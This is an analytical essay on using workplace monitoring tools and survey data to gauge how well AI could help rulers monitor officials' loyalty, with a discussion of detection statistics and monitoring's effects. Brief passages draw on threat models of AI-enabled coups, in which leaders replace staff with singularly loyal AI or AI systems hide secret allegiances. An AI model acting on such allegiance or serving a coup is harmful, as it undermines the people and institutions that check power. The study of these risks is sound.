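# Using workplace monitoring tools to track how well AI could monitor officials' loyalty

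## What loyalty surveillance is and which workplace tools resemble it

Loyalty surveillance is the monitoring of officials, soldiers and other state personnel to find those who may disobey, defect, leak secrets or conspire. Governments have long done it with informers, secret police and party representatives inside army units. AI could do much of the same work from messages, personnel files and computer logs, with far fewer people. It is hard to find out how well AI could do this, because the governments most interested in the answer keep their systems secret.

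Private employers do something similar, and less secretly. A workplace monitoring tool is software that an employer uses to record, score or predict the behaviour of its staff. Some of these tools measure how much people work. Others search messages for discontent, or estimate who will resign, leak documents or join a union. Researchers can sometimes check the results against what the staff later did, so the record of these tools might indicate how well AI could help a government monitor its own officials. This hypothesis depends on how closely the two kinds of monitoring resemble each other, and on whether the workplace tools work.

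### Why rulers need cooperation, and how monitoring might stand in for loyalty

A ruler's orders do nothing until other people carry them out. *It's Time to Worry About DOGE's AI Plans* (2025), a post on security technologist Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, argues that new US presidents' sweeping executive orders often have no real effect until public servants change what they do, and that the number and continuity of those servants slow any change. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the AI strategy research institute Forethought, says that even a dictator needs soldiers for force, civil servants for government and a workforce for the economy. All of these people have some room to resist. An official can use discretion in carrying out an order, refuse it, or expose it.

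Tom Davidson, who wrote that report with Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, gave an example from Ghana in a podcast interview with Filan, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*. Soldiers who had taken power there met such wide dissatisfaction that they handed it back.

Soldiers who hate a regime may still defend it, though. Davidson draws on *Seizing Power*, a book by the political scientist Naunihal Singh, to explain why. Each soldier obeys because he expects the others to obey and to arrest anyone who does not. A coup succeeds when the plotters replace that expectation with a new one, for instance by capturing a radio station and announcing that the senior generals are with them. If nobody contradicts the announcement, people begin to act as if it were true. A tenth of an army can defeat the rest this way because, although most of the other soldiers may prefer the old leader, they do not know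 that their colleagues prefer him too, and it is dangerous to ask.

On this account, a ruler could manage with officials who are not loyal, provided that they expect to be caught if they disobey and expect everyone else to comply. Loyalty makes people obey when nobody is looking, and monitoring makes those occasions rarer. It would work partly through detection, since a ruler who learns of a plot early can remove the plotters before they find allies, and partly through deterrence. A conspiracy has to begin with one person telling another what he thinks, and people who believe that someone reads their messages may never take that step.

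The closest thing to a historical test of this idea is the political officer, or commissar, a loyalist whom a regime commissions into its own army to watch for disloyalty. *Don't turn around, der Kommissar's in town* (Matthews, 2022) describes how these officers gather intelligence inside their own units and report to the regime, often through the ruling party, so that it can move against alleged plotters. Mozambique introduced political officers in 1978, three years after a failed coup, and went more than forty years without another, despite a long civil war. In a sample of dictatorships from 1950 to 2010, Matthews found strong evidence that political officers prevent coup attempts. They do little to defeat a coup that has already begun, because they are scattered across units and have no force of their own. The evidence on prevention calls for some caution because political officers tend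 to come with a strong ruling party. Earlier research attributes much of the low coup risk to such parties, and comparisons between countries can only partly separate the two effects.

Political officers also have to be loyal, which is why regimes recruit them from particular groups. So a ruler who cannot trust his army needs other people he can trust, and someone has to watch them too. AI might greatly reduce this problem. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) describes a dramatic fall in the cost and labour of sustaining large-scale surveillance, and Weber (2025), in *China's AI-Powered Surveillance State*, argues that AI can reduce the Chinese Communist Party's reliance on human police, although he expects the population's unpredictability to remain the party's weak point. Both discuss surveillance of the public, but if the same saving were available inside the state, a few trusted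 people could watch a very large number of untrusted ones. The ruler would still need some trusted people as long as humans had to run the system, read its output and make the arrests.

A second difficulty is getting accurate information. Wintrobe (2001) starts his analysis of autocracy from what he calls the dictator's dilemma, the insecurity of never knowing how much support one really has. *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2024) re-examines a version in which repression makes the ruler less secure because it cuts off information about discontent. Software that reads officials' messages might provide this information without anyone having to volunteer it, but officials who know about the software will write with it in mind. In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) apply the economist Timur Kuran's term "preference falsification"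 to citizens under surveillance, who feign loyalty and so mislead the ruler about their grievances, and officials have at least as much reason to feign loyalty.

Monitoring is therefore an imperfect substitute. Officials who obey only because someone is watching have no reason to take risks for the ruler once the monitoring stops, and Singh's account implies that they could all change sides at once if they expected him to fall. A ruler who relied on monitoring alone might remain badly exposed to a large plot even if he were very safe from small ones.

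### Watching people and replacing them

Forethought's report is mainly concerned with scenarios in which a leader replaces human staff with AI systems that are "singularly loyal" to him, so that nobody remains who could refuse an order. Under loyalty surveillance, the human staff keep their posts and can still refuse, but the leader is more likely to find out, and to find out early.

To replace soldiers and civil servants, a leader needs AI that can do their jobs, including the physical ones. Forethought wrote in April 2025 that all the risks it described depended on AI much more advanced than existed at the time. Monitoring the same people requires AI that can read what they write, follow what they do on their computers and pick out the cases worth a closer look. This is easier, and a government might manage it years earlier, without any visible change in who holds which office.

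Forethought's report points out that governments often have legal powers they lack the staff to use, and that cheap AI labour would let them use those powers fully, with more surveillance and selective enforcement against opponents. But this is only one of several ways it lists that AI could help a head of state remove checks on his power. Most of the proposed safeguards also concern other risks, such as AI systems that might take part in a coup or hide a secret allegiance. The safeguard most relevant to loyalty surveillance is a general rule that government AI should not serve partisan interests.

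In practice, using AI to monitor officials would overlap with using it to replace them. AI monitoring already replaces informers and analysts, and a leader could use the results to decide which officials to replace first.

### Why the capability is hard to observe

Little public information is available about such systems. In 2022 a science centre in Hefei, in eastern China, posted a video about a device that its researchers said could determine party members' loyalty using facial scans and a polygraph. Radio Free Asia's *Chinese researchers develop device they say can test loyalty* reports that the post soon disappeared, though a text summary survived on the Internet Archive. This evidence doesn't show whether the device worked or whether the party ever used it. Democratic governments also have reasons to keep such systems secret. Ivanova (2025), in *Musk's DOGE reportedly deploys AI to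 monitor federal workers for anti-Trump sentiment*, describes one reported case in the United States. The law there protects civil servants from punishment for their politics, so an agency that looked for disloyalty would have good reason to hide it.

Even someone with full access to a government's files might not be able to tell how well its system worked. When a ruler fires an official for suspected disloyalty, nobody learns what that official would have done. The people who supply the data also have their own interests. Anastasopoulos and Lian describe how local officials in a dictatorship underreport incidents when the central government wants stability and exaggerate threats when it wants vigilance, while vendors overstate the reliability of their products.

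An experiment could in principle avoid these problems, but no researcher could ethically run it, because it would require building a working system for finding disloyal officials and testing it on real officials.

### Workplace tools and the tasks they resemble

Employers have fewer reasons to keep their monitoring secret. Brookings' *How AI can enable public surveillance* notes that some American firms track keystrokes or facial expressions to see what staff are doing and who may be underperforming, and that many states allow this. Other tools go beyond measuring work. The table matches five kinds of tool with the loyalty surveillance task that each most resembles. Here and below, a "flag" is a mark a tool puts on a person or message for human attention.

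| Workplace tool | Task of loyalty surveillance | What the tool records | How and when the truth comes out | How hard people try to hide it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity score | Checking that officials carry out orders | Keystrokes, time in each program, tasks completed | Within days or weeks where managers can count the output; often never where the work is a matter of judgement | Moderately: some staff fake activity, but most have little to conceal |
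| Sentiment flag | Finding disaffection | Wording of emails, chats and survey answers | Rarely, since the target is a private attitude; later conduct and anonymous surveys give indirect checks | Moderately, and more so once staff know that someone reads their messages |
| Resignation score | Predicting defection | Length of service, pay, promotions, absences | Within months, when personnel records show who left | Weakly: people keep a job search quiet, but the penalty for discovery is usually small |
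| Leak flag | Detecting disclosure of secrets | File access, downloads, printing, outgoing messages | After an investigation, sometimes years later; some leaks never come to light | Very strongly: discovery can mean dismissal or prosecution |
| Union-risk score | Anticipating collective refusal, such as a mutiny or a mass walkout | Complaints, staff turnover, features of the workplace, contacts among staff | On a public date, if workers petition, vote or strike; campaigns that fade early may leave no record | Strongly at first, then hardly at all once the campaign is public |

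The last two columns show a problem with using this evidence to learn about loyalty surveillance. Tools are easiest to check where people hide least. Resignation scores are the clearest example. An employer can check them by waiting to see who leaves, and people who plan to leave take few precautions because quitting is legal and ordinary. Leaking is much closer to what a ruler fears, but the evidence on it is the worst. A company can test a leak detector only on leaks that someone eventually discovered. Those are likely to be the clumsier ones, so the test will tend to make the tool look better than it is.

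If Singh is right about coups, an official's private opinion of the regime is a weak guide to what he will do, because people who detest a ruler keep obeying while they expect others to obey. Even a perfect detector of discontent would then flag many harmless people in an unpopular government. Union organizing is a closer parallel to a coup than discontent is, since workers may also keep quiet until they know that enough colleagues will join. But organizing is legal in many countries and usually ends in the open, and conspirators cannot count on either.

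Each pair in the table involves similar tasks, but a result from one side might not hold on the other. Workplace results could overstate how well AI would monitor officials' loyalty, because officials with their careers or lives at stake may hide far better than employees do. They could also understate it, because states can tap private phones and interrogate colleagues, while employers cannot.

### How to measure accuracy

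The target behaviour is what a tool is meant to detect or predict, such as leaking. Suppose an organisation has 10,000 staff, 100 of whom will leak, and its tool flags people as follows.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will leak | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Will not leak | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 575 | 9,425 | 10,000 |

The base rate is the share of people who show the target behaviour, here 100 in 10,000, or 1%. Recall is the share of those people whom the tool flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of everyone else whom the tool flags, here 495 of 9,900, or 5%. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, here only 80 of 575, or 14%.

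Overall accuracy, the figure that vendors and headline writers prefer, is close to useless here. The tool classifies 9,485 of the 10,000 people correctly, or about 95%. A tool that flagged nobody would catch no leakers, yet it would be 99% accurate.

A tool with low precision can still be useful. An investigator who read only the 575 flagged files, instead of all 10,000, would find 80 of the 100 leakers. Lift measures this advantage by dividing precision by the base rate. Here it is about 14, meaning a flagged person is about 14 times as likely to be a leaker as someone picked at random.

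Most tools of this kind give each person a score, and someone then chooses the score above which a person is flagged. AUC (short for "area under the curve") rates the scores without using a threshold. It is the chance that the tool scores a random real case above a random other case, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUC can't be calculated from the table alone, because the table records flags but not scores. If the tool had only two scores, "flag" and "no flag", a random leaker would outscore a random other person 76% of the time and tie 23% of the time. Counting each tie as half a win gives an AUC of 0.875.

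Precision depends heavily on how rare the behaviour is, but AUC and recall do not. Suppose only 10 of the 10,000 will leak and the tool is as good as before. It now makes 8 correct flags and about 500 wrong ones. Precision drops below 2%, while the AUC stays at 0.875 and lift rises slightly, to about 16. A vendor could truthfully advertise that AUC and lift even though about 98% of the tool's flags are wrong. Anyone comparing tools therefore needs the base rate alongside every other figure.

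Moving the threshold trades one error for the other. With a stricter threshold, the tool in the first example might catch only 50 of the 100 leakers but wrongly flag only 1% of everyone else. It would then flag 149 people, a third of them leakers, and miss the other 50 leakers. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this choice "the autocrat's calibration dilemma": a ruler who lowers the threshold punishes more innocent people and provokes a backlash, and one who raises it misses real opponents. They illustrate the effect of rarity with a 99% accurate system that scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats. It would catch most of the ten but also flag roughly 10,000 innocent people.

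They overreach when they claim that no amount of processing power can change this arithmetic, because the result depends on the error rate, which better AI may lower. For half of the flags in their example to be right, the system could wrongly flag only about one innocent person in 100,000. That is a very demanding standard, and whether AI can meet it depends on the evidence available and on how well people hide disloyalty. Their argument is also about whole populations. A government that monitors a few thousand senior officials has fewer people to check and far more information on each, and may care less about wronging some of them.

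### Capability, deployment and effect

An indicator built on workplace tools could track capability, deployment or effect. Capability is how well AI can perform a task, such as accurately identifying leakers from a given set of records. Deployment is which tools organisations have bought and switched on. Effect is what changes as a result, such as fewer leaks by employees or fewer coup attempts by soldiers.

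How widely a tool is used can differ from how well it works. Laws, costs or staff resistance may keep an employer from using an effective tool, and many organisations buy tools that do not work. Iran's government installed AI-driven street cameras to enforce its dress code for women, but Anastasopoulos and Lian report that women continued to defy the code in public.

Surveillance can also affect behaviour when the technology is weak. Anastasopoulos and Lian distinguish what AI can do from what people believe it can do, and argue that citizens who think the state sees everything will censor themselves even when nobody is watching. They call this the "panopticon bluff", after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which inmates never know whether the guard is looking, and they expect it to stop working once people see the system fail. Some tools can have an effect without predicting anything.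 During a banking scandal in the Chinese province of Henan in 2022, local officials reportedly turned depositors' Covid health codes red to stop them from travelling to a protest. The software's accuracy in estimating infection risk did not matter, because officials could change the codes themselves.

The same distinction limits what we can learn from the history of political officers. Matthews measured the occurrence of coup attempts. If soldiers attempt fewer coups where political officers serve, the officers may have uncovered plots, or soldiers may have been too frightened to begin any, and a count of attempts cannot separate the two. An AI system that replaced the officers would have to detect plots accurately in the first case, but in the second it might only need soldiers to believe that it could.

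Researchers can measure a workplace tool's capability by testing it on recorded data. Its effect is harder to establish, because employers that install monitoring often change other things at the same time. Deployment is the easiest of the three to measure, since employers buy most of these tools from vendors and sometimes report in surveys which ones they use.

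## Measuring how widely employers use these tools

In the summer of 2024 the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, ran the first representative employer survey to compare countries' use of "algorithmic management", meaning software that does some or all of a manager's tasks. Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu (2025), in *Algorithmic management in the workplace*, analysed answers from more than 6,000 mid-level managers at firms in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and the United States. In the United States, 90% of managers said their firm had at least one such tool. The figure averaged 79% across the four European countries and was 40% in Japan.

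These numbers are much too broad to serve as an indicator of loyalty surveillance. *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?*, the OECD's summary of the survey, lists the 15 uses that counted. Four are ways of instructing staff, such as allocating shifts, and four are ways of evaluating them, such as keeping a leaderboard. The other seven are ways of monitoring them, from recording working time to tracking location or fatigue. A firm with any one of the 15 counted as an adopter, so a restaurant chain whose only tool drew up the weekly rota would count. The software did not need to contain AI, and software that only collected data on workers could qualify.

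### The figure for monitoring messages

Monitoring the "content or tone of conversations, calls or emails" is much closer to loyalty surveillance than the other 14 uses. *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections*, a summary by TUAC, which represents trade unions at the OECD, puts employers' use of it at 55% in the United States, 6% in Europe and 8% in Japan.

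TUAC's summary is unclear about whether these are shares of all firms or only of firms with monitoring software. *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace* (De Micheli, Dente and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Parliament, gives the same 6% as a share of firms, which favours the first reading. Some kind of monitoring tool was in use at 90% of American firms, 67% of European firms and 32% of Japanese firms, so on the second reading the shares of all firms would drop to about 50%, 4% and 3% respectively. The United States has by far the highest share on either reading.

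Checking such figures against each other can catch copying errors. De Micheli and colleagues state that 33% of European firms use basic monitoring tools, but also that 44% use software that tracks working time, which they give as an example of such a tool. These figures are inconsistent, because every firm that uses the example also uses a basic monitoring tool. The OECD's figure for monitoring tools is 67%, so the 33% may be the share of firms that have none.

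Even the narrow item covers more than searches for discontent. It would include a call centre that scores its agents for politeness as well as a bank that scans chats for resentment. It could also miss some monitoring, because a mid-level manager may not know what the firm's security department reads.

### How a broad definition inflates the figure

On average in Europe, 79% of firms use at least one of the 15 tools, and 67% use some form of monitoring tool. About 44% track working time, 15% track the speed of work and 12% track location. Only 6% monitor the content or tone of what staff say and write, so using the 79% figure as evidence that employers read messages would overstate the practice about thirteenfold.

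Much of this comes from the length of the list. Suppose that 10% of firms used each of the 15 tools, and that having one tool made a firm no more likely to have another. The share of firms with none would be 0.9 to the 15th power, or about 21%, and the other 79% would count as adopters. The match with the real European figure is a coincidence, since real firms tend to adopt several tools together. With a list of five tools, the same assumptions give 41%, so a researcher can raise the headline number just by adding questions.

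According to the OECD's *AI and work*, 76% of US managers reported ten or more of the 15 tools, whereas European firms most often had between three and five. US adoption was about 90% for each of the three categories. American firms may really be this uniform, perhaps because they buy large software packages, but the same pattern would appear if some respondents said yes to almost everything. The 55% figure for messages suggests that many managers did distinguish between the items, though it might still be somewhat too high.

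### Asking workers instead

The European Commission's AIM-WORK survey asked workers similar questions. Gonzalez Vazquez, Fernandez Macias and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Monitoring, Algorithmic Management and the Platformisation of Work in Europe*, report on telephone interviews with 70,316 people across all 27 EU countries in late 2024 and early 2025. To their knowledge, 12% said, their employer monitored calls or emails, while 11% reported monitoring of keystrokes, screens or documents, and 7% reported monitoring of social media profiles or other public online activity.

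In the four European countries that the OECD also covered, 11% or 12% of workers reported monitoring of calls or emails, about twice the share of firms that reported monitoring content or tone. The two results may be compatible. The Commission's question does not mention software, so a supervisor listening in on calls would count. Also, if large firms monitor more than small ones, the share of workers employed by firms that monitor will exceed the share of firms that do so, although these firms may not monitor all their staff.

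AIM-WORK also provides rare data on people who resemble the targets of loyalty surveillance. Among policy administration professionals, many of whom are civil servants, 30% said their employer monitored their calls or emails, compared with 18% of police officers. The first group had only 180 respondents, so its margin of error would be about seven percentage points even with ideal sampling. The survey did not ask why employers monitored staff, and a ministry might monitor email for reasons unrelated to loyalty, such as catching viruses.

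Workers can report only the monitoring they know about. Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues acknowledge that this may lower their figures, and only about half of the workers who reported monitoring said their employer had told them about it. Hertel-Fernandez (2024), in *Estimating the prevalence of automated management and surveillance technologies at work*, points out that workers may also wrongly assume that tools are in place. His survey of 1,273 US workers found that 68.5% reported some electronic monitoring, but this includes cameras, which 45% reported. Among those who regularly used computers, phones or tablets at work, 52% said someone monitored that use. That is about 43% of all workers, and the figure does not show whether anyone looked at what they wrote.

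Surveys of the same country in the same year can give very different figures. De Micheli and colleagues compare four from 2024. In Germany, the OECD found that 78% of firms used algorithmic management, while a survey by the EU's workplace safety agency found 16.5%. Two surveys of German workers gave 47.5% and 38.1%. The OECD asked about software that partly or fully automates a task. The safety agency asked about "machines, systems or computers", included workplaces with as few as five employees, and interviewed whoever knew most about health and safety. The surveys also rank countries differently. Denmark had the highest share of affected workers in one and was below the EU average in another. Anyone who compared one survey's 2024 figure with another survey's figure for a later year could easily see a large increase even if use had not grown.

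The most recent publications don't resolve this. Eurofound's *Algorithmic management in European workplaces* (2026), from the EU agency for working conditions, finds that 19% of employees say a computer program monitors their performance. It was published in October but uses interviews from 2024, which are old for a subject involving AI. CEC European Managers' *Supervisors or System Stewards?* (2026), from an association of managers, cites a survey by Eurofound and the European Labour Authority in which two thirds of "participating workers" had their communications and screens monitored. This is more than five times the AIM-WORK figure for calls and emails, but the participants may not represent the whole workforce. The choice of sectors can also skew results. FEPS's *Computer in command* (2024), by a progressive think tank and its Nordic partners, found algorithmic management among 76% of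 workers, but it surveyed only union members in sectors like warehousing and telemarketing, where such tools are especially common.

### Consultancies, vendors and market forecasts

Hertel-Fernandez also lists several figures from consultancies. Gartner found that the share of large businesses with electronic monitoring had doubled since the start of the pandemic, to about 60%. International Data Corporation reported in 2022 that nearly 70% of North American employers with at least 500 staff used monitoring tools. In a PricewaterhouseCoopers survey the same year, 37% of human resources leaders said they already monitored the productivity of remote workers. Hertel-Fernandez notes that such private research often lacks transparent methods. Two of these surveys also leave out small employers, which use such tools less.

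Vendors' customer counts are even harder to interpret. A vendor may count trial users, or firms that bought a package for some other feature and never turned on the monitoring. Two vendors may count the same employer, so their totals can't be added up. Customer counts also don't show how many of each customer's staff the tool covers.

Market forecasts measure spending, which can grow without wider use if prices rise or analysts include more kinds of products, such as time clocks. They also cover future years, and their publishers have customers who want the market to be large. Similarly, the labour group Coworker.org found hundreds of technologies on sale for monitoring and managing workers, which shows that investors and developers expect demand but not that employers use the products.

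The table compares the sources as measures of one thing, the share of employers that use software to analyse what staff say and write.

| Source | Who supplies the answer | What counts | Must it use AI? | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milanez and colleagues: any tool | Mid-level managers | Any of 15 uses, including shift planning | No | Far too high |
| Milanez and colleagues: content or tone | Mid-level managers | Monitoring of conversations, calls or emails | No | Mixed: includes call-centre scoring, but managers may not know of covert scanning |
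| Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues: calls or emails | Workers in the EU | Any monitoring that the worker knows of | No | Mixed: low awareness against loose wording |
| Hertel-Fernandez: any monitoring | Workers in the US | Cameras, location, devices and productivity | No | Far too high |
| Eurofound: performance | Employees in the EU | A computer program that monitors performance | No | Unclear, since most such programs need not read messages |
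| Consultancy surveys | Mostly large employers | Varies, often any monitoring | Usually not | Too high |
| Vendors' customer counts | The seller | Contracts, sometimes trials | Depends on the product | Too high |
| Market forecasts | Analysts | Revenue from the products they include | Depends on the analyst | No direct measure of use; tends to exaggerate growth |

None of the surveys separates AI from other monitoring tools. They can show that an employer monitors messages, but not whether it uses a list of forbidden words or a language model that can follow an argument.

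### What the gap between countries suggests

Vendors can sell much the same software in the United States and Germany, so technical capability probably explains little of the gap between 55% and 6%. Differences in digitalisation do not explain it well either. The OECD describes Japanese business as less digitalised, and Japanese firms use far fewer of these tools overall. Yet if TUAC's figures are shares of all firms, about a quarter of the Japanese firms with any monitoring tool monitor content or tone, compared with about a tenth in Europe and three fifths in the United States. European firms therefore seem to avoid this use in particular.

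Law is one likely reason that levels of monitoring differ between countries. Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues suggest that restrictions in Germany and Greece may help explain their low levels of monitoring, although the share of German workers who report monitoring of calls or emails, 11%, is close to the average. EU-wide rules can't explain differences within the EU, where that share ranges from 6% in Sweden and Finland to 25% in Malta.

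Worker resistance may also matter. Among firms with no algorithmic management, cost was the most common reason for not using it in every country. In Japan and the four European countries, staff resistance came second, cited by 56% to 67% of these firms. In the United States, a lack of skills came second. This is only indirect evidence about reading messages, because the question covered all 15 uses and went only to firms without any of them, which make up a tenth of the American sample. American workers may object less. Workplace Insight's *Workplace monitoring is a fact of working life in the US* describes a survey in which 69% said that their employer monitored them an appropriate amount, although workers whose communications were monitored were more likely to find it excessive.

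Employers use these tools in unionized workplaces too. De Micheli and colleagues report that 47% of EU workers with a union or safety representative experience algorithmic management, compared with 32% of those without, probably because workplaces with representatives tend to be larger. *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance* (2026), from the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, reports that about 38% of surveyed U.S. union members said their contract had a provision on such tools. The most common kind requires the employer to tell workers about them.

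If law and resistance explain much of the gap, low adoption in Europe is weak evidence that a government would struggle to monitor its officials. Adoption might depend heavily on restraints that the government could remove.

### Why adoption can rise without accuracy

An employer can have good reasons to buy a tool that detects very little. Eurofound notes that regulatory compliance may drive adoption in finance and transport. A bank that must supervise its traders' messages needs a system to show its regulator, whether or not it catches anyone. Other employers may get a sentiment score through an update to office software they already had, or adopt one because they want staff to feel watched.

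Buyers may also be slow to notice that a tool does not work. In the OECD survey, 60% of managers thought algorithmic management had improved their decisions, but 27% of users reported they could not follow the software's logic. Managers' satisfaction is weak evidence that a tool is accurate when nobody compares its flags with what staff later did. The US Government Accountability Office warns in *Digital Surveillance* (2025) that some tools may rely on flawed productivity benchmarks, so a firm could use one for years and become more confident in a bad measure.

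Accuracy can also improve while adoption stays the same. If a vendor replaces a keyword search with a language model, its existing customers may have a much more capable tool, but a survey that counts customers would show no change.

### A question to repeat every year

The best starting point for a yearly series is the OECD's survey item on monitoring the content or tone of conversations, calls or emails. It is narrow, has a 2024 baseline in six countries, and covers something a government would need to do to monitor officials' loyalty. Researchers should keep its exact wording, because even an improvement would break the comparison with 2024. They can put refinements into follow-up questions, which should ask what share of staff the software covers, whether a language model does the analysis, and whether the aim is customer service, security or finding out what staff think. Another could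 ask whether anyone has checked the software's flags against later events.

A mid-level manager is not the ideal person to answer all these questions. The survey could also put them to whoever runs security or compliance at some of the firms, and ask a sample of the firms' workers what monitoring they believe is happening. The difference between the two sets of answers would give a rough idea of how much monitoring goes unnoticed.

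The sample has to be large enough to detect a change. With 1,000 firms per country, roughly the size of the OECD's samples, a figure of 6% has a margin of error of about 1.5 points. Two yearly samples of that size would need to differ by about 2 points before the rise was clearly more than chance, so adoption could grow from 6% to 7.5% without the surveys clearly showing it. Surveying the same firms each year would reduce the error in measuring change.

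Existing data are collected too infrequently. Surveys of American union organizers, which Hertel-Fernandez cites, found that employers used electronic surveillance in 14% of union elections between 1999 and 2003 and in 32% between 2016 and 2021. Part of the increase may reflect organizers learning to look for it. Surveys more than a decade apart could miss the whole period in which AI became good at reading messages.

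## Checking whether productivity scores measure work

Surveys of adoption don't show whether monitoring tools do what employers buy them for. Productivity scores are the workplace counterpart of checking that officials carry out orders. They are a good place to start testing the tools because some jobs have an output that anyone can count.

### How activity becomes a score

The software logs events, such as keystrokes, the program open on the screen, the barcodes a warehouse worker scans or the length of phone calls. It then labels each stretch of time as productive or idle. A spreadsheet might count as productive and a news site as idle, and several minutes without a keystroke might count as idle whatever is on the screen. The software then multiplies the time in each category by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a norm, such as the team's average or a target that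 management has chosen.

Upwork, an online marketplace for freelancers, has tracking software that sends a screenshot and a summary of activity every ten minutes while a freelancer's clock is running. BuzzFeed News' *Upwork Freelancers Who Want Guaranteed Pay Have To Opt In* reports that Upwork treats this log as proof of work and pays the freelancer if the client doesn't. The log may be good evidence that somebody was at the keyboard, but it is much weaker evidence that the client got anything useful.

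Some systems act on the idle label without adding anything up. *Watched but Not Seen* (Jansen, Noorda and colleagues, 2026) describes webcam software for home workers at the call-centre company Teleperformance. If the software detects no keystrokes or mouse clicks, it takes a photo of the worker and sends it to the manager.

Microsoft's Productivity Score, released in 2020 as part of its office software, rated organisations on how much their staff used tools such as email, chat and shared documents. At first managers could also see figures for named employees, including the number of days each person had used a given tool. After privacy advocates objected, Microsoft removed the names and kept only figures for the whole organisation. It said it had never designed the product to score individuals. The data would have been a poor measure of individual work anyway, since someone who sends messages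 on twenty days a month has not necessarily achieved more than someone who sends them on ten.

### Comparing scores with output

The obvious check on a score is to compare it with a separate measure of what the same people produced. A researcher could take 200 data-entry workers, count each worker's correct entries, and calculate the correlation between that count and the score. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means the two measures are unrelated and 1 means they rise and fall together perfectly. The second measure has to be independent of the score. A supervisor's rating would be a poor choice if the supervisor had already seen the score, because the two might then agree even if both were wrong.

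Research on the effects of monitoring mostly compares monitored employees with unmonitored ones, so it doesn't settle whether productivity scores measure work. Bhave's *The Invisible Eye?* (2014) comes closer. In a field study of task performance, it found that shorter gaps between assessments of an employee went with better call quality. A second study, in two call centres, matched data from the monitoring system with data from employees and their supervisors, as a test of accuracy would need to do. But the main finding is about how often employers check, and it does not show that a score ranks good workers above bad ones. An employer who buys a commercial score should treat its accuracy as unproven until someone has tested it against that kind of data.

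Checking a productivity score against actual work is easiest in jobs where the employer can count output, but the check matters least there because the employer can do without the score. In jobs such as policy work, experts could grade a sample of finished work without seeing the scores. This is expensive, and disagreements among the experts would limit how strongly the scores could correlate with their grades. A score that passed the test among data-entry clerks could still fail among policy analysts, so any accuracy figure needs to be reported with the job it was measured in.

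### Whether people work more when employers monitor them

A score that measures work badly might still raise output, if staff work harder because they feel watched. Much more research exists on whether monitoring has this effect. In 2022, Daniel Ravid, a management researcher at the University of New Mexico, conducted a meta-analysis, which pooled the results of earlier studies. It covered more than 23,000 subjects in laboratories and workplaces, including call-centre staff and police on patrol. According to Scientific American's *Bosses are using AI to spy on employees' productivity*, the meta-analysis found no correlation between monitoring and performance, and monitoring of any type tended to increase stress.

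A preliminary version, *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2020), gives effect sizes for a smaller pool of 17,512 people. *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) separately pooled 70 samples. The table shows the average correlation between monitoring and each outcome, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

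| Outcome | Ravid and colleagues (preliminary) | Siegel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | 0.05 (−0.01 to 0.12) | −0.01 (−0.06 to 0.03) |
| Stress | 0.19 (0.15 to 0.23) | 0.11 (0.05 to 0.17) |
| Job satisfaction | −0.02 (−0.12 to 0.08) | −0.10 (−0.16 to −0.04) |
| Counterproductive behaviour, such as loafing | – | 0.09 (0.02 to 0.16) |

These numbers are small. Suppose half of a large workforce is monitored. A correlation of 0.11 means that a random monitored worker would be more stressed than a random unmonitored one about 56% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. For performance, the top of Siegel and colleagues' interval corresponds to about 52%. The two analyses probably share many underlying studies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

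The link between monitoring and stress deserves some weight, because Siegel and colleagues found a correlation of 0.16 in field studies and none in the laboratory, where subjects have no job to lose. Telling people why they are monitored may not help much. In *An expanded view on electronic monitoring*, Siegel, König and Jörg (2025) surveyed blue-collar workers in 29 German organisations and again linked monitoring to stress. They found no sign that the link depended on the purpose workers saw in the monitoring or on how far they took part in decisions. Jansen and colleagues found that, among 3,089 Dutch employees, those under more electronic monitoring felt less recognised at work, while monitoring by supervisors and colleagues had no such association.

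The result for counterproductive behaviour is less certain because almost all the evidence comes from field studies, and employers may install monitoring where staff already misbehave. If monitoring does provoke some of this behaviour, a government that scored its officials could create some of the resentment it was trying to detect.

### Why the average is near zero

The evidence suggests that monitoring helps performance in some places and harms it in others, even though the average effect is about zero. In the preliminary analysis by Ravid and colleagues, the middle 80% of true effects on performance are estimated to fall between −0.18 and 0.28. *Electronic Monitoring at Work* (König, 2024), a review of the field, also concludes that the overall effect on performance is neutral, and suggests that the averages are so small because opposing effects cancel out. For example, monitoring might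 push someone to work harder but also make him feel distrusted, which would lead him to do less than he could.

An experiment on Upwork produced this kind of cancelling. In *The Effects of Digital Surveillance and Managerial Clarity on Performance*, Kala and Lyons (2025) hired freelancers to enter data and tracked all of them through the site for the first two hours. They then split the workers into a more productive half and a less productive half, based on how many cells each had filled in correctly. For the remaining six hours, they randomly varied who was still tracked and whether they justified that decision by citing the worker's own results.

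Averaged over everyone, tracking made no significant difference to output. The effects on particular groups were much larger, according to Clark's article *Digital Monitoring is No Substitute for Engaged Management for Remote Work Success*, written for the University of California San Diego, where Lyons works. Top performers who could work without tracking, but were not told why, produced about 17% less than those who stayed under it. Scientific American puts the drop at nearly 20% and reports that output did not fall when the researchers told these workers they had earned the freedom. In the weaker half, by contrast, workers who had to stay under tracking, again without being told why, produced about 17% less than those who could turn it off.

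The explanation workers were given seems to have mattered more than the software. The first result doesn't prove that tracking works, even though good workers slackened without it. If tracking had kept them productive, removing it should have reduced their output whatever the researchers said. Lyons interprets the results as a sign that workers want to understand how managers make decisions. The experiment had 434 workers in six groups, or about 70 in each, so the exact size of the drops is uncertain. Eight hours of data entry also cannot show how people behave after a year of tracking.

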